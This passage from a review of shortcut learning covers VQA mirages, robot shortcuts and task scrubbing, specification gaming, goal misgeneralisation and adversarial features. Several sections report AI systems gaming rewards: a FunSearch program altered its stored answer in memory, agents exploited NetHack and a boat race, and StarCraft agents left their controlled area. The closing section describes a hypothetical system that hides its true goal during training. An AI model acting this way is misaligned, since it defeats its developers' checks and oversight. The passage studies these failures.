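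The full method adds an earlier stage that trains the model to match questions with the right pictures. It lowered the mirage rate in all ten models tested, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. An AI judge produced these figures, and a comparison with human labels suggests it overestimated them. The main drawback is that models sometimes refuse to answer even when they have the right picture. Over four training runs of the same model, the rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals.

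### Robots that follow the scene

*Vision-language-action models* control robots by turning camera pictures and a written or spoken instruction into movements. The formula for VQA applies with the roles reversed, so the instruction helps training only if it adds information that the picture lacks. Suppose the cup is green in every demonstration of "put the cup on the right" and purple in every demonstration of "put the cup on the left". The colour then predicts the movement perfectly, and the instruction adds nothing.

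Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, define the fault with four quantities: the task T given by the instruction, the visual information U needed to carry it out, an irrelevant visual cue Z, and the action A. The intended rule chooses actions from U and T, while the shortcut uses Z in place of T:

- intended: π(A | U, T)
- shortcut: π(A | U, Z)

The training data contains only the matching pairs (T₁, Z₁) and (T₂, Z₂), so both rules fit it. The test uses the crossed pairs (T₁, Z₂) and (T₂, Z₁). In the cup example, the robot hears "right" and sees a purple cup. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. A robot can also fail without taking the shortcut, for example by dropping the cup, so a low shortcut rate doesn't guarantee success.

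In the first simulated test, the cue was the camera's viewpoint, which differed between two tasks that involved picking up a bowl. A trial counted as a shortcut if the gripper was nearer the wrong bowl position when it first closed. Models with different vision-language components behaved very differently after training on the same demonstrations. The robot model built on Qwen2.5-VL, the component with the best general benchmark scores, had a high shortcut rate.

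Gerigk and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of a crossed trial with its average representations of the two matching pairs to see where the cue takes effect. Their *action margin* is the distance to the pair with the same instruction, minus the distance to the pair with the same cue, divided by the distance between the two pairs. For example, distances of 3, 1 and 4 give a margin of 0.5. A positive margin means that the cue dominates. The margin closely tracked the shortcut rate across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint. Blocking inputs layer by layer showed that visual information generally pushed the early layers towards the cue. In some models, the instruction corrected this in later layers.

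### Scrubbing the cue

The repair, called *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the visual features alone, and trains the visual part of the robot model to make that classifier fail. The table gives results before and after scrubbing for the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate | Success, matching pairs |
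|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing failed in one of the three π0.5 runs, where the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. In a second simulation, where the cue was the background colour, scrubbing reduced π0's shortcut rate from 100% to zero but lowered its success on matching pairs from 94% to 85%.

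Scrubbing doesn't remove the cue, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual features. Gerigk and colleagues argue that scrubbing works because the features keep changing during training, which makes the instruction a steadier guide. Penalising attention to the image worked less well. π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%, even though the instruction had become the main influence on its internal representation of the action.

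The simulated results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the strength of the scrubbing partly by its success on crossed pairs. The tests on a real robot avoid this problem, since they reused the strengths from the first simulation. The robot had to place a cup, and both the cup's colour and a blue towel in the background matched the instruction during training. On crossed pairs, scrubbing raised the success rate of one SmolVLA variant from 0% to 100% and cut its shortcut rate from 100% to 0%. It raised another variant's success rate from 47.5% to 92.5%. However, the team trained only one model for each condition, and all the experiments involved just two tasks. With many tasks, some differences between scenes would be useful, and it is unclear how scrubbing would affect them. The method also needs a task label for every demonstration.

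### Directing attention to the relevant objects

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, direct the robot's attention to the right parts of the picture rather than to the instruction. A separate network uses the instruction to produce a mask marking the robot and the objects it needs. During fine-tuning, an additional loss penalises the difference between the mask and the robot model's attention. After training, the robot model doesn't need the mask, and it still receives the whole picture.

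Sun and colleagues tested the method by adding irrelevant objects to the scene. With three to five of them on a simulated table, the method raised π0.5's success at stacking blocks from 61% to 88%, and at a long kitchen task from 22% to 59%. On a real robot, it raised success at assembling a drawer among unused furniture parts from 30% to 67%, with 30 trials for each figure. It usually improved success in familiar scenes too. Training image classifiers to produce better attribution maps had changed their behaviour much less, but the two settings differ too much to identify the reason.

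These success rates aren't comparable with those for scrubbing, because Sun and colleagues didn't test each instruction with each cue. A robot could ignore the extra objects and still disregard its instructions. The mask would also do little to stop a robot from relying on the cup's colour, since the cup is one of the objects it is supposed to mark. Scrubbing can deal with a cue on the object itself if the developers have labelled the tasks. Masks instead require people to mark the relevant regions in example videos, and Sun and colleagues warn that the method may fail when those regions are ambiguous, hidden or unlike the examples.

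## Where the fault lies: the objective, the data or the learner

If a robot places a cup according to the cup's colour and ignores its instructions, engineers could blame the training loss, which never required it to use the instructions. They could also blame the demonstrations, in which each colour always went with the same instruction, or the network, which relied on colour when the words would have worked equally well. Researchers disagree about where the fault lies, and the answer affects whether a team writes a new loss or collects more demonstrations.

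### A badly chosen objective

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. A skin classifier that calls a lesion malignant because there is a ruler in the photograph seems to fit this definition. It makes few mistakes on the labelled photographs, but dermatologists wanted it to judge the lesion itself.

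Victoria Krakovna's public list of examples has included this case. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) mentions it alongside a mushroom classifier that relied on the alternating order of edible and poisonous examples. The list also includes CycleGAN, as does the collection Krakovna co-wrote with Dharna and colleagues.

Krakovna, however, restricts the term to clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. The two image cases differ in whether other training images would remove the fault. If rulers appeared equally often beside harmless and malignant lesions, the skin classifier's loss would penalise reliance on them. CycleGAN's loss would still encourage hiding information in the maps with any realistic collection of aerial photographs and street maps, because the maps would always lack details needed to reconstruct the photographs. The loss is therefore more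 clearly at fault in CycleGAN than in the skin classifier.

The ruler case is also a fault in the objective if the objective is taken to include the data. Training minimises an average error over a particular distribution of images, so the choice of photographs helps determine what is minimised. Rudner and Toner take this broader view. Their examples of misspecification include a screening tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had hired, which gave lower ratings to résumés containing words such as "women's". The error formula may have been ordinary, but the training examples made similarity to past employees a proxy for being a good candidate.

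Even an explicit reward has to be judged together with its environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. If the targets had been elsewhere, the same reward probably wouldn't have led the agent to circle.

If the objective is wrong, more data of the same kind won't help, but a new objective should. Results on Waterbirds provide some support, since group DRO raised accuracy on the group where it was lowest without new images. But group DRO failed when the training set contained no birds on unusual backgrounds, so a better objective still needed suitable data. Rudner and Toner describe inverse reward design, in which a system treats its written objective as only one piece of evidence about what its designers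 want. This can make the system more cautious in unfamiliar situations, although they warn that such methods come with no guarantees.

### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Krakovna uses "reward gaming" for cases where the designers have chosen the wrong reward, as in the boat race. She distinguishes this from "reward tampering", where they have implemented the reward incorrectly or left its calculation open to interference. Her example of tampering is an agent in the video game Qbert that found a bug worth millions of points. When she drew this distinction, she knew of no real agent that had gained control of the channel delivering its reward.

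Dharna and colleagues report a case involving FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to write mathematical programs and checks each program's output against a stored answer. One of its programs located that answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the task easier.

Most of the image cases are gaming. The robot hand changed what the evaluators saw, and the lettering changed what LLaVA read, but neither changed how the reward was calculated. Gaming therefore needs a different remedy from interference with the reward. Engineers can protect a stored answer from interference without changing the reward, but such protection would not have helped with the robot hand, because a single camera could not show depth.

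It isn't always clear how to classify a failure. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run outside the area where the researchers' software controlled them, so that the game's own competent AI took over the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary of that area to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues therefore class the behaviour as breaking a constraint, but say they would have called it exploiting the reward if the researchers had added a penalty instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says tampering can also be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

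### Correct feedback that fits several goals

Shah and colleagues count the ruler case as goal misgeneralisation, not specification gaming, along with the pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals and a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. The researchers who trained the wolf network created that fault deliberately, by using only pictures of wolves with snow in them. Krakovna co-wrote the paper with Shah, so she has helped to place the ruler in both categories.

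Their argument is that feedback can be correct for every training example and still fit more than one goal. They illustrate this with a program that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices and uses no neural network. Alice strongly dislikes stops, and she also dislikes night flights and high prices. The program gives each flight a score of

θ₁ · cost + θ₂ · stops + θ₃ · night

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. It then looks for weights that rank Alice's choices first. Her true weights are (−1, −5, −3), but (1, −5, 2) also fit. In one of the examples, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 units over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her true weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, and the other weights give 9, 1 and 3. Both sets put her choice first. But the second set favours expensive night flights,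 and with those weights the program booked the flight Alice would have liked least in the test.

Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the system is still capable of the intended task. Their provisional test is whether brief further training would get it to perform the task well. A "goal" here is a task that fits the system's behaviour, and the definition doesn't require the system to want anything.

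Researchers trained a game-playing agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow a guide that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of ability. When they gave it a guide that took the wrong order, it followed skilfully and kept losing points, doing far worse than an agent that acted at random. A competent system with the wrong goal can therefore do more harm than one that breaks down.

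They don't report the further-training test for the image classifiers. Results on Waterbirds suggest that some of these classifiers would pass it. Retraining only a network's last layer raised accuracy on the group where it was lowest, so the earlier layers must already have contained much of the information needed to recognise the birds.

D'Amour and colleagues make a distinction that helps to explain the dispute. They call a failure structural when the unwanted rule scores better than the intended one, as with the cows on grass. Surgical ink can cause this kind of failure, because a doctor who marks a lesion may know something that the photograph doesn't show, in which case the most accurate rule for the training distribution has to use the ink. They call the problem *underspecification* when the two rules score equally well, as with the stars and moons.

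Shah and colleagues call feedback incorrect when the highest-scoring behaviour is undesirable. By that standard, a structural failure looks more like specification gaming, and a tie between rules more like goal misgeneralisation. How to classify the ruler then depends on whether it improves predictions even for a classifier that reads the lesion as well as possible. The developers' brief remark about rulers doesn't establish whether it does.

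### Fifty networks with the same test score

To show that underspecification occurs in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from the same model pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection. They then stress-tested the copies on artificially degraded pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

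| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy one standard deviation above the average would identify 22.1% of the pixelated images, and one the same distance below, 17.3%. Scores on the ordinary test did little to predict which copies would do better on pixelated images. Pairs of copies also gave different answers for 50.9% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

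However, random variation explains only a small part of the failure. Every copy did badly on pixelated images, and the average fall of 56 points is far larger than the differences between copies. D'Amour and colleagues reason that a structural failure should produce the same defects in each copy. But a shared defect doesn't prove that the failure is structural, because a learner may arrive at the same solution every time even when others fit the data equally well. For example, the networks that Scimeca and colleagues trained consistently relied on colour when shape predicted the labels equally well.

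D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical imaging. They trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a camera type absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between copies on these images than on the standard test. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the new type. A hospital that tested only the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer one of these two copies to the other.

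If the problem is underspecification, developers should run stress tests and add examples that separate the possible rules. In the game where an agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position during training. Varying it within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere in the level.

Knowing what to vary is difficult. Shah and colleagues point out that designers often leave out the necessary variety even in image classification. They also suggest keeping several rules that fit the data and asking a person when the rules disagree, much as DivDis does during training. But a system that required all the rules to agree might ask for help too often to be useful.

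Improving a system's general abilities may not fix a specification failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting the results of its actions and the other predicting their reward. If the reward model is biased, predicting results more accurately can make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

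### Useful patterns that people can't see

Another view is that the learner has made no mistake, because the patterns it found do predict the labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defends this view for adversarial examples, such as the faintly altered maps that CycleGAN turned into a chosen photograph.

They treat a feature f as any calculation that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

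E[y · f(x)] > 0

so that its sign tends to match the label. A useful feature is robust if the match survives the worst alteration δ from a permitted set:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature can be useful without being robust. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, and a feature might add some of them and subtract the rest. Changing every number by one brightness level in the right direction would shift the total by 3,072, although nobody would see a difference.

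To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which the visible objects had the wrong labels:

1. They took an ordinary image, say of a dog, and chose another class, say "cat".
2. They altered the image very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat.
3. They gave the altered image the label "cat", although people would still see a dog.
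4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

One version assigned each new class at random, and the other used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
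| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule provides the more striking evidence, because a network that learned from the visible animals would call every dog in the test a cat. The new network was right far more often than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10, so it must have relied largely on the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

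Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, using a network trained to resist small alterations to build images that contained mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance to such alterations. Sensitivity to faint patterns therefore depends partly on the data, even when the training method stays the same.

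Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge several objections. Gabriel Goh found that when the new labels were assigned at random, some visible features still matched them slightly, which could explain a small part of the accuracy. This doesn't explain the result when the labels followed a fixed rule, because the visible features then pointed to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that don't use predictive features and can't teach a new network to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, so their result explains some of them but not necessarily all.

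*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives a rival explanation: a network represents more features than it has units, so the features can interfere with one another. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, more of the fault lies in how networks store information.

The patterns may not be entirely invisible either. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers had given to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them. The paper still agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that these features are useful for prediction and are not just noise from one training set.

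The experiment doesn't show whether the patterns would help on images from elsewhere, because the test images came from the same collections as the originals. A faint pattern in an animal's fur might still be useful with another camera, while a compression trace might not. Both would count as useful features under the definition. The result therefore shows that there can be good statistical reasons for a network to use a cue that people can't see, but not that the cue is safe to rely on.

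Ilyas and colleagues conclude that designers must build human preferences into training. One way is to minimise the loss after the worst permitted alteration:

E[max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

Like group DRO, adversarial training changes the objective by replacing an average loss with a worst-case loss. It can lower ordinary accuracy because it discourages the network from using information that does predict the labels. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" warns that an attribution map can't be both easy to understand and faithful while the network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people. Making the map look sensible would only hide those patterns.

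### An ordinary engineering fault

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues that dataset bias is real but people exaggerate its importance. Engineers routinely use image networks in new settings with considerable success. If bias often made working systems useless, Branwen says, critics should have plenty of real examples and wouldn't need an invented story about tanks.

As evidence, Branwen cites a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who trained classifiers on one image collection and tested them on others. The accuracy of a car classifier fell from 57% on ImageNet to 36% on PASCAL. But no classifier's accuracy fell close to zero, so they had learned something that carried over.

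Branwen also includes genuine failures. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich recalled a project to classify 54 kinds of insect, in which students photographed the specimens in alcohol one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and an attribution map showed that the classifier was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich's advice, which required no new loss function, was to randomise the order of photography even without knowing what cue this might remove.

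Branwen doubts that the ruler and the ink are faults at all. Doctors will presumably go on measuring and marking lesions that worry them, so these signs of concern may improve predictions in practice. A field trial that followed patients to a final diagnosis could settle the question. Branwen's objection to treating every unintended cue as an error is reasonable, but accurate predictions aren't enough if the purpose is to give the doctor an independent opinion.

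Branwen also says that dataset bias tends to correct itself, because a system's mistakes in use become new examples for the next round of training. This requires someone to discover the mistakes and record the right answers. If a classifier misses a collapsed lung because the patient has no chest drain, a later diagnosis could correct the error, but only if the hospital links it to the earlier X-ray.

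Branwen worries more about wrong reward functions. More representative data can't repair them, and a better learner will exploit them more effectively. On this view, image shortcuts are a reason to collect data carefully and test more, but they are a misleading model of the most dangerous AI failures.

### Exploits in stronger systems

Dharna and colleagues argue that unexpected solutions persist in more capable systems and can become harder to anticipate. Their clearest case comes from NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and the program counted the task as complete when the Oracle's symbol was next to the player.

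The researchers used a language model's judgements of progress to encourage exploration. Their agent succeeded in 40% of attempts, but without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like random characters, often including the Oracle. Earlier algorithms hadn't found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

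Greater ability can also lead a system away from an exploit. In Minecraft, an agent pretrained on videos of people playing learned to make a crafting table appear in its inventory without building one. It received the reward but couldn't use the table to make better tools. A version trained on videos of the early game learned to build real tables, which led to larger rewards than the trick did.

Most of these cases involve flawed rewards or environments rather than biased collections of photographs, so they contradict Branwen less than they first seem to. The sharper disagreement is about repair, because Branwen expects errors from dataset bias to lead to their own correction, while Dharna and colleagues argue that retraining a system after each newly discovered exploit can't reliably protect it from unforeseen ones. Their 26 cases show that exploits occur across many kinds of system, but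 they chose these for being surprising, so the sample can't show how common exploits are.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah et al., 2022) links goal misgeneralisation to more serious risks. It describes two hypothetical advanced systems that behave identically during training. One does what its designers intend. The other has a different goal but knows that its designers will penalise it for acting on it. Designers couldn't tell the two apart through correct feedback, just as they can't use labels to tell a shape rule from a position rule when both fit every picture.

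The analogy supports only part of the argument. An image classifier can pass its tests using the wrong rule without detecting that it is being tested, and nothing in the ruler or hospital cases suggests that those classifiers detected it. Evidence about deception has to come from systems that can plan and reason about their situation. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so those examples are weak evidence of how often it would arise by accident. They suggest measuring this by changing features in tests that stayed constant during training and counting how often a system pursues the wrong goal.
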